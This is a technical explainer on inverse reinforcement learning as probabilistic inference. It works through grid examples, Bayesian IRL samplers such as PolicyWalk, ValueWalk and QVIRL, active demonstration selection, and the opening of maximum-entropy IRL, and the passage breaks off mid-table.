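# Inverse reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference, and learning human values from demonstrations

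## Inferring a reward function from behaviour: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent may be a taxi driver, a pilot or a robot. Using this record and a model of how the surroundings respond to each action, the learner looks for a reward function, which gives each state or action a number representing how much the agent wants it. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a high total reward. IRL is called inverse because it starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function.

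Reward functions are hard to write by hand, which gave engineers a practical reason to infer them from behaviour instead. A driver on a highway, for example, trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down how much weight each factor should get. Few people could write down their moral values as a formula either, and some researchers later proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn those too.

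### A decision problem on six squares

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple example, a robot starts at the bottom left of a grid with two rows and three columns. The bottom middle square is mud, the bottom right square is the goal, and the top row is plain ground. Each square is a state. The actions are horizontal or vertical moves to an adjoining square, and every move succeeds. Entering the goal earns a reward of 10 and ends the trip, entering the mud earns −3, and every other move earns 0. With γ at 0.9, each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth.

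A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally from then on. At the starting square the robot can go right or up. Going right gives a reward of −3 at once and the 10 one step later, when it is worth 9, so the Q-value is 6. Going up leads round the mud and gives the 10 on the fourth move, so the Q-value is 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. The optimal policy is therefore to go up, because that action has the higher Q-value.

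In larger problems nobody can trace every route, and algorithms instead solve the Bellman equation, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out as the common ground of IRL and a branch of economics:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of taking the best next action.

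### The inverse problem

In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs over time and a model of its environment. He had models of human and animal behaviour in mind (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Inverse optimal control is an older version of IRL from control engineering, in which the unknown is a cost to minimise. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 found a necessary and sufficient condition for a linear policy to be optimal when the system is linear and the cost quadratic. Kalman's problem starts from the optimal policy itself, whereas IRL usually starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions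 that may be few and noisy.

The first IRL algorithms came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began by characterising every reward function under which a known policy is optimal. Call the demonstrator's action in each state a₁, write P for the table of transition probabilities under an action, I for the identity matrix and R for the list of rewards by state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction by Jordan Alexander, gives their condition, which must hold in every state and for every other action a:

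(P_a₁ − P_a) · (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0

Multiplying the inverse matrix by R gives the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. Multiplying a transition table by these values gives the expected value of the next state. The inequality therefore requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as good as any alternative action would.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, because every behaviour is then optimal, including the one the learner observed. The robot's detour also fits many other reward functions. It remains optimal if the goal reward is doubled to 20 and the mud penalty to 6, and with the goal reward held at 10, any mud penalty above 1.71 makes the detour the better route. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed because the data do not determine a unique answer.

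Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by rules of thumb. They preferred rewards that made the demonstrated action much better than the next best one, and they penalised large rewards so that most states would get zero. Both rules are reasonable, but nothing in the demonstrations justifies either one. In the grid, the first rule alone would set the mud penalty to the maximum the designer allowed.

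### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to act well without settling the question. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which are measurable properties of a state such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something. For any policy π one can compute μ(π), the expected discounted total of each feature along a trip. The policy's expected reward is then w · μ(π), where w is the list of unknown weights. If the learner's totals lie close to the demonstrator's, their rewards must lie close as well:

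|w · μ(π) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)‖

If a learner's feature totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its reward is within ε of the demonstrator's for every set of reward weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. Each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε. The designer can then pick a policy from the collection by inspection, or have the learner draw one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals close to the demonstrator's.

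With k features, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ). This bound does not depend on the number of states, which is the method's main attraction, but it is very conservative. For 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total, it gives about 100,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence.

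In practice Abbeel and Ng needed only a few demonstrations. They used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, a handful of which carried reward, and made 30% of moves go in a random direction. A rival method that repeated the demonstrator's action wherever it had a record of one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations to do as well. But the test favoured feature matching, because they had defined the true reward as a weighted sum of the features that the algorithm received.

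Their second experiment used a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style, though they had to judge this by eye because there was no true reward to score against. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. The mathematics treats good and bad aims alike, which matters a good deal when the goal is to learn ethics.

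Abbeel and Ng stated that the weights their algorithm finds are not guaranteed to recover the demonstrator's reward function. Matching the totals does not determine the behaviour either. A driver who tosses a coin before each trip to choose a lane, then stays in it, can have the same average lane counts as one who weaves between the two lanes all the way.

### Actions as noisy evidence

Real demonstrators are also inconsistent. Suppose the robot takes the detour on four days and cuts through the mud on the fifth. If every action must be optimal and the goal is worth 10, the fifth trip rules out every remaining mud penalty except 1.71, at which the two routes tie.

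The probabilistic methods avoid this by treating each action as evidence about the reward, more or less likely under each candidate. That takes a formula for how likely. The usual one describes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of β times their Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the demonstrator picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 99% at β = 5. For any β above zero, a larger gap between the Q-values also makes mistakes rarer.

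Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. As Rawat and Rust explain, Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987, assumes that people pick the best option, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see. If those hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, the observer sees choices that fit the Boltzmann formula. (The economists' Q-values also allow for hidden reasons in later choices.) Under the first reading, the robot's trip through the mud was a mistake, but under the economists' reading the robot had some reason for it that day, so an observer who calls it a mistake has misjudged what the robot wanted.

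With the formula in hand, the likelihood of a candidate reward function is the probability of the recorded actions if that candidate were true: one multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices. Maximum likelihood picks the candidate with the highest product. Bayes' rule starts instead from a prior, the probability of each candidate before seeing the data, and arrives at a posterior, its probability afterwards:

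posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

Suppose the learner is sure that the goal's reward is 10 and initially considers two mud penalties, 3 and 0, equally probable. Suppose also that β is 1 and the learner uses only the robot's choice at the starting square. If the penalty is 3, the robot goes up, taking the detour, with probability 78%. If the penalty is 0, the short route is better and the robot goes up only 15% of the time. Seeing one detour therefore raises the probability that the penalty is 3 from 50% to 84%, and seeing a second raises it to 96%. A third trip, straight through the mud, lowers it to 87% without ruling out either penalty.

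This also makes the zero reward less of a problem. If every reward were zero, the robot would go up or right with equal probability, and ten detours in a row would be about 90 times less likely than under the mud penalty of 3. Other ambiguities remain. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves each probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a demonstrator is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Researchers usually assume a value for β or a scale for the rewards.

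### Learning a reward and learning to act

Copying a demonstrator's behaviour may not require a reward function. Imitation learning copies the mapping from states to actions directly, as one would train any classifier. Apprenticeship learning is the broader term for using demonstrations to decide how the learner should act, either by copying that mapping or by inferring a reward function.

When a robot copies demonstrations, a small error can put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it has no example to follow. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The survey also notes that learning from recorded human demonstrations has solved tasks on which the reinforcement-learning methods compared with it failed, so copying is not always the weaker choice.

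Inferring the reward is useful because it may still apply when circumstances change. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless without changing the reward. If a wall is put across the top right square of the grid, a robot that copied the detour goes up, turns right and gets stuck. A robot that learned the rewards recomputes its Q-values, finds that crossing the mud is still worth 6, and crosses. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. The policy learned by imitation failed completely, while a reward function inferred from demonstrations let the ant develop a new crawling gait.

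But the learner needs the right reward function, or one close enough to it. Mud penalties of 3 and 12 both make the detour optimal in the open grid, but they lead to different behaviour once the wall is up. At 12, the total penalty for getting to the goal exceeds the reward for reaching it, so the robot should stay where it is. Rawat and Rust note that rewards which produce identical behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. The ambiguity is harmless while the learner stays in the demonstrator's environment, but it matters in new environments, where an inferred reward was supposed to be most useful.

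Four papers developed the probabilistic approach. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir put a prior over reward functions and sampled from the posterior. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole routes instead of single actions. Monica Babes and colleagues dealt with demonstrators who have different aims in 2011, and James MacGlashan and Michael Littman modelled a demonstrator who plans only a few steps ahead in 2015. In a 2016 paper on how a machine might learn what is ethical, David Abel, MacGlashan and Littman grouped the four as ways to learn from demonstrations.

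## A probability distribution over reward functions: Ramachandran and Amir, 2007

Demonstrations usually contain too little information to identify a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir gave the example of a demonstrator who keeps returning to one state. From there, the next move leads by chance either back to the same state or to one of two others. The demonstrator may value that state for itself or hope to reach one of the other two. Ng and Russell's rules of thumb would pick one explanation, whereas Ramachandran and Amir gave each a probability, an approach researchers call Bayesian IRL.

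### Actions as evidence

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its total reward, which excludes an agent that takes random actions to explore. They also assume that its policy is fixed, so its choices do not depend on the time or on earlier events. Given a reward function, the actions are then independent pieces of evidence, which justifies multiplying their probabilities.

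The demonstrator need not be perfect, because the likelihood of an action is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a; R)), as in the Boltzmann formula, with the Q-value computed for the reward function R.

A small example has one state, two actions, a₁ and a₂, and three hypotheses about what each action is worth. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third, β is 2, and the demonstrator chooses a₁ twice and then a₂.

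| Hypothesis | Q-values of a₁ and a₂ | Probability of choosing a₁ | Likelihood of a₁, a₁, a₂ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.881 | 0.0925 | 0.40 |
| Prefers a₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.119 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.1250 | 0.54 |

Indifference is the most probable hypothesis even though the demonstrator chose a₁ twice as often as a₂, because someone who preferred a₁ would choose a₂ only 12% of the time. If the third choice had also been a₁, the hypothesis that the demonstrator prefers a₁ would have a posterior probability of 0.84.

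### What the priors express

With so little data, the prior matters a great deal. Ramachandran and Amir discuss five priors, the first four of which treat each state's reward as independent of the others.

The uniform prior makes every reward between −Rmax and Rmax equally probable, and suits a learner who knows only the range. Under the Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), and the Laplace prior, proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), most states are expected to have rewards close to zero. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak at zero and thicker tails, so it makes a few large rewards more probable.

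Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Beta prior for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and most others have low ones. The prior's density is U-shaped, with peaks at both ends of the reward range. But the version they print is symmetrical, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones, which doesn't fit a problem with few goals well.

The fifth, the Ising prior, comes from the physics of magnets and links neighbouring states:

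P(R) ∝ exp(−J · Σ R(s)R(s′) − H · Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours, J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts all rewards up or down. With the minus sign as printed, J must be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir state, without including a proof, that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, provided the demonstrator's policy is optimal and the learner knows the full policy. The algorithm's penalty on large rewards then amounts to a belief that most states have zero reward.

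### A constant that is not constant

Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior differs from the calculation in the table:

P(R | demonstrations) = (1/Z′) · exp(β · Σ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) · P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir treat Z′ as the same for every reward function. But the probabilities of the available actions must add up to 1, so each is divided by a sum that depends on R. In the example, this sum is e² + 1, or 8.39, for someone who prefers a₁ and 2e, or 5.44, for someone indifferent. Leaving it out changes the three posteriors to 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and preferring a₁ becomes the most probable hypothesis.

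The error grows if we raise both of the indifferent hypothesis's Q-values from 0.5 to 1.5. The demonstrator would behave as before, so the correct posterior stays at 0.54, but the posterior under the 2007 formula rises from 0.24 to 0.99.

The formula therefore favours reward functions that raise all Q-values together. Raising the reward of a state never lowers any Q-value, so under a uniform prior, a reward of Rmax in every state has the highest posterior probability, whatever the demonstrator did. Every policy is optimal under that reward function. The posterior mean is less affected than the maximum because the formula's value rises most with the rewards of the states that the demonstrator's actions lead to.

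In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) called the exponential term "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They normalised over actions, as in the table, and put a prior on β instead of fixing it. Later work on Bayesian IRL generally normalises too, and often credits the normalised formula to the 2007 paper. Ziebart and colleagues objected instead to assigning probabilities to single actions at all.

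### Acting on the mean reward

A learner that must report one reward function can report the posterior mean. Write R̄ for the mean and R̂ for the learner's estimate. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E‖R − R̂‖² = E‖R − R̄‖² + ‖R̄ − R̂‖²

The cross term vanishes because R − R̄ averages to zero. The learner cannot affect the first part, and the second is zero only if the estimate equals the mean. (For absolute instead of squared error, the best estimate is the median.)

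Apprenticeship learning asks for a policy, and it might seem necessary to test each policy against every possible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this is unnecessary: the best policy under uncertainty is the optimal policy for the mean reward. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under a policy π. The state values are then the product that appeared in Ng and Russell's condition:

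V(π, R) = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · R

The matrix does not depend on R. The value of a fixed policy is therefore linear in the rewards, and the average of the values equals the value of the average:

E[V(π, R)] = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · E[R] = V(π, R̄)

The optimal policy for R̄ therefore has the highest expected value in every state. The loss from following π is the best achievable value minus V(π, R). Since the expected best achievable value does not depend on π, the same policy also minimises the expected loss, summed over states. If the example's Q-values are the payoffs of a one-off choice, their posterior means are 0.67 for a₁ and 0.33 for a₂. The learner should choose a₁, even though the most probable hypothesis is that the two actions are equally good.

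The theorem as stated also covers other ways of combining the losses, such as the square root of the sum of their squares. The proof does not support this broader claim, and the claim is false. Suppose there are two junctions and two equally probable reward functions, A and B. At the first junction, turning left loses 1 if A is true, and turning right loses 1.1 if B is true. At the second junction, turning left loses 1 if B is true, and turning right loses 1.1 if A is true. Turning left is better at both junctions under the mean reward, and turning left twice loses 1 whichever reward function is true. Turning left and then right loses 1 and 1.1 under A and nothing under B. Its expected sum of losses is 1.05, which is higher than the 1 from turning left twice. But the square root of the sum of squares is 1.49 under A and zero under B, so its expected value is 0.74, which is lower than the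 1 from turning left twice.

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), objected to using the posterior mean. In their example, five states form a chain with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action usually moves right, and the other returns to the left end. The demonstrator always tries to go right, and the learner must infer only the rewards at the two ends, both between 0 and 1. The policy for the posterior mean chooses the return action in the first state, contradicting the demonstrations, while the policy for the most probable reward function matches them.

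This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the best expected result given the learner's beliefs but not agreement with the demonstrator. Here those beliefs were poor. Choi and Kim centred their Gaussian priors on the true rewards, but a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 is almost flat between 0 and 1. Truncating the priors to that range moves their means from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54, so they give the learner little reason to go right.

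In Choi and Kim's tests on larger grids, the most probable reward function produced policies with higher value than the mean did in seven of eight comparisons. They called it consistently better, but in the eighth comparison the mean's policy lost 0.35 in value while the other lost 1.63. Under a uniform prior, the mean's reward weights were also closer to the true weights every time.

### The PolicyWalk sampler

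No convenient formula gives the posterior mean, even for a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir instead estimated it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random point on a grid in the space of reward functions, which has one dimension per state. Compute the optimal policy for it.
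2. Pick one of the neighbouring grid points at random as a proposal.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards. For a fixed policy this is the same linear calculation as in the proof above.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's own action, the policy is no longer optimal. Repair it with policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The new policy usually differs little from the old one, so a few rounds are enough.
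5. Move to the proposal if its posterior probability is at least as high as that of the current point. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay.
6. Return to step 2. After many rounds, average the rewards visited.

In the three-hypothesis example, a walk at "indifferent" that proposes a move to "prefers a₁" would accept it 74% of the time, and would always accept the reverse move. The acceptance probability depends only on the ratio of the two hypotheses' posterior probabilities, so the learner never has to compute Z′.

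Such a walk is useful only if its distribution soon stops depending on where it started. Ramachandran and Amir proved that under a uniform prior this distribution comes within ε of the posterior in a number of steps of order N² · log(1/ε), where N is the number of states. The proof requires Rmax to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They called this "not really a restriction", because multiplying the mean reward by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy.

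Shrinking the rewards does change the posterior, however, because the likelihood depends on β times the Q-values. With 1,000 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −0.001 and 0.001, two Q-values can differ by at most 0.02. At β = 1, the better of two actions then has a probability of at most 50.5%, so the learner treats every demonstrator as almost random. Raising β in proportion to N would restore the strength of the evidence, but the theorem would no longer apply, because its bound contains the factor exp(4βN · Rmax/(1−γ)). Even with Rmax at 1/N and β at 1, that factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem establishes polynomial growth in a special case but gives little guidance on how long a real run should be.

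### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the rewards from a Gaussian. They used two imperfect demonstrators. One learned by trial and error, and they stopped it before it reached the optimal policy. The other maximised its reward over a fixed number of steps that was slightly too small for the problem. Neither chose actions by the exponential formula, so the learner's model of them was somewhat wrong, as it would be for people.

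With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk's reward estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. The smaller loss of value is more informative, because distance from the true rewards partly reflects the scale that each method assumes. In a 16-state problem, Ramachandran and Amir also compared samples from the posterior with reward functions that had actually produced the same demonstration, and the two sets of points looked very similar.

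Another experiment tested the Ising prior on adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state records the agent's position and facts such as whether it has the key or whether a door is locked. States that differ in one fact often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. The Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors. So knowledge of a problem's structure can make up for some missing demonstrations, at least when it is correct.

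Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis got less favourable results for the 2007 method. In tests on 100 random MDPs and 100 random mazes, its policies were no better than the demonstrator's on average and were often significantly worse. The starting point of the walk mattered most, so they started it from Ng and Russell's solution. Their own sampler clearly outperformed the demonstrator, which is possible because a learner that attributes some actions to noise can pursue the inferred reward without repeating the demonstrator's mistakes. But their demonstrators followed the normalised formula exactly, which gave their method an advantage.

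### Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

A posterior also shows where the learner is uncertain, so the learner can request the demonstrations that would help most, an approach called active IRL. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) showed how three earlier rules for choosing demonstrations can waste requests.

In 2009, Manuel Lopes and colleagues proposed that the learner ask about the state where it is least certain of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Suppose that in one state the first action yields a reward of either 5 or 7 and the second yields 1, while in another state either action might be better. Under this rule, the learner can end up asking about the first state, where it already knows what to do. In 2018, Daniel Brown and colleagues proposed starting the demonstration in the state from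 which the learner's policy might lose the most reward, but the uncertain decision may come much later on the route.

In 2023 Sehee Kweon and colleagues used a rule that selects whole trajectories through states where the demonstrator's next action is hard to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested this rule on a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the demonstrator's choices stay unpredictable but give no information about the reward. The rule selected a demonstration from the jail every time.

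Their own rule, PAC-EIG, classifies the learner's current choice in each state as correct, approximately correct or wrong compared with each alternative. The learner then requests the demonstration expected to reduce uncertainty about these labels the most. In the jail grid, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs, both with this rule and with a second one that selects demonstrations for their expected information about the reward itself.

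Bajgar and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the expected number of questions needed to reach a policy that is within ε of the best possible with probability 1 − δ. It was the first such guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes, but it is extremely loose. For 100 squares, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ both 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion questions. In their experiment on a 100-square grid, a variant that gives more weight to states the learner expects to visit met the same standard within 50 questions. On a 64-square grid where trips could start anywhere, Brown's rule did about as well as theirs.

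Ramachandran and Amir left open how well an inferred reward would serve a learner whose environment works differently from the demonstrator's. In that case, it may help to ask for demonstrations in a different environment. In the grid with mud, for example, a careful robot's detours in the open grid cannot distinguish a mud penalty of 3 from one of 12, but a demonstration with the wall in place would.

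*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing among such variations. The learner first collects demonstrations in every available environment. Once its estimate is reliable enough, it collects them in the environment that would be most informative about the most uncertain parts of the reward. It tracks a region of plausible rewards instead of a full posterior, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Villin and colleagues proved that the loss in the worst available environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

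### The cost of repeated planning

Asking one question at a time requires recomputing the posterior after every answer, and even one PolicyWalk run takes a lot of computation. The likelihood depends on the optimal policy's Q-values, and finding them for a proposed reward function requires solving a planning problem. PolicyWalk's shortcut helps only while the optimal policy changes slowly. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that when planning requires a neural network, one solution can take hours, and a sampler needs thousands of solutions.

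Choi and Kim avoided much of this computation by searching directly for the most probable reward function and reusing policies they had already computed. Reusing policies alone made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. But their method produces a single reward function, with no measure of how uncertain it is.

Chan and van der Schaar kept a distribution over rewards but simplified it. Their method, AVRIL, uses variational inference, which fits a simple distribution, here a bell curve, as closely as possible to the posterior. One neural network gives the mean and variance of the reward in each state, and a second gives the Q-values. A penalty keeps the rewards and Q-values roughly consistent with the Bellman equation. Both networks train together, so the method doesn't have to solve a planning problem repeatedly.

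This made Bayesian IRL feasible on hospital records. Chan and van der Schaar used intensive care data to infer clinicians' goals in deciding whether to ventilate a patient and whether to give antibiotics. AVRIL predicted the recorded decisions more accurately than the methods they compared it with. For an otherwise average patient, the inferred reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below normal, which is medically sensible, but there was no true reward to check it against. AVRIL also understates the uncertainty about the reward, because it learns a distribution over rewards but only one set of Q-values, so the rewards must all fit a single policy.

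Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the direction of the calculation. Getting from rewards to Q-values takes planning, but getting back takes only a subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

In the grid with mud, going right from the start has a Q-value of 6 and leads to a square whose best action has a Q-value of 10. The reward for the move must therefore be 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3, the mud penalty. Because rewards can be recovered this way, their sampler, ValueWalk, moves through sets of Q-values. At each step it computes the likelihood from the Q-values, works out the rewards by subtraction, and computes the prior from those rewards. The calculation is smooth enough to have a gradient, so the sampler can take long steps towards probable regions instead of small random ones.

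On a nine-state grid, the samples from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk did not differ significantly. The gap in speed between the two methods widened as the grid grew. To measure the two improvements separately, Bajgar and colleagues also timed a version of PolicyWalk that used gradients but still planned from rewards to Q-values. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent sample.

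| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times faster than PolicyWalk. Using gradients made it about 13 times faster, and working in Q-values made it a further 24 times faster. ValueWalk was still slow on larger problems, taking 2 to 19 hours on simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. However, ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach the demonstrator's level.

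### Q-based variational IRL

In August 2026 Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, QVIRL, fits a simple distribution as AVRIL does, but over Q-values, as in ValueWalk. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers used to calculate how the uncertainties about different Q-values are correlated. These correlations are important because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, so the uncertainty about how good two actions are may be large even when there is little uncertainty about which is better.

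Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. Both parts need an approximation. QVIRL computes rewards by subtraction, which requires the distribution of the highest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several normally distributed variables is not normally distributed, so QVIRL approximates it with a 1961 method by Charles Clark that takes the actions two at a time and replaces each maximum with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance.

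For the likelihood, it must average the Boltzmann formula over uncertain Q-values. It does this approximately, by dividing the gap between two mean Q-values by

√(1 + 3β²v/π²)

where v is the variance of the gap. With β = 2 and a known gap of 1, the demonstrator picks the better action 88% of the time. If the gap has a variance of 1, the predicted probability falls to 79%.

Bajgar and colleagues first checked the distributions over rewards on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations each. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it 90% of the time, ValueWalk's 89% and AVRIL's 52%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, the policies for the mean reward scored 71 with QVIRL, 75 with ValueWalk and −22 with AVRIL.

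They also tried policies that maximise the average result over the worst 10% of the posterior. This addresses a risk that the mean-reward theorem leaves out, because a learner that maximises only the expected result will accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough gain. With ValueWalk, these policies raised the worst-case score from 60 to 62 and left the true score about the same. With QVIRL, they raised the worst-case score only from 49.0 to 49.7 and cut the true score from 71 to 67. QVIRL seems to describe the middle of the posterior better than its extremes, which matter most for these policies.

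In a driving simulator, the learner changed lanes and speed on a highway among other cars. QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to drive about as well as the demonstrator, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up after three demonstrations.

QVIRL was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. Given 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740. QVIRL played no better than IQ-Learn, but it gave much higher probability to demonstrator actions that it had not seen in training.

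QVIRL's uncertainty estimates were also good enough to help choose which demonstrations to ask for. In small grids, it chose almost as well as ValueWalk, whereas AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 questions. In the spacecraft task, QVIRL did much better than asking at random. The demonstrators in all these tests were simulated agents that followed the Boltzmann formula, and the learner was given the correct β in every experiment except one that tested wrong values.

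## Maximum entropy and the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers: Ziebart and colleagues, 2008

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood treats every action as a separate choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this can give equally good plans different probabilities. They instead assigned probabilities to whole paths, complete sequences of states and actions such as one drive across a city. They tested the method on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

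### Three equally good routes

In their example, three routes from A to B have the same total reward. Route 3 separates from the others at A, while routes 1 and 2 share a road before they split. A driver who follows the Boltzmann formula takes each of the two options at A with probability 50%, because the best route after each is equally good. Drivers on the shared road then split evenly again, so route 3 gets 50% of the trips and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues wanted a model that gives each route one third.

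Researchers call this problem label bias, a name from work on labelling sequences such as the words of a text. Routes compete only with the alternatives at the same junction, so a route that passes many junctions loses probability at each one. The worst route can be the most probable. If route 3 is worse than the others by 0.2 and β is 1, it gets 45% of the trips, and the two better routes get 27.5% each.

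Equal shares are not always more realistic, though. Suppose routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a traffic island they pass. Most people would call that one route, but a model that counts it as two gives it two thirds of the traffic. Only data on real drivers can show which model is more accurate.

### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues started from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's feature totals match the demonstrator's. Write f(ζ) for the feature totals of a path ζ, and f̃ for the average totals in the demonstrations. The path probabilities must then satisfy

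Σ P(ζ) · f(ζ) = f̃

Many distributions do, as in the earlier example of the driver who tosses a coin to choose a lane.

To choose among the candidates, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which they took from a 1957 paper by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) · log P(ζ)

The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the data. This distribution makes some paths more likely than others only as far as the feature totals require.

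Suppose a driver has three routes, which cross zero, one and two bridges, and averages 0.5 bridge crossings per trip. All three distributions below match that average.

| Distribution | No bridge | One bridge | Two bridges | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
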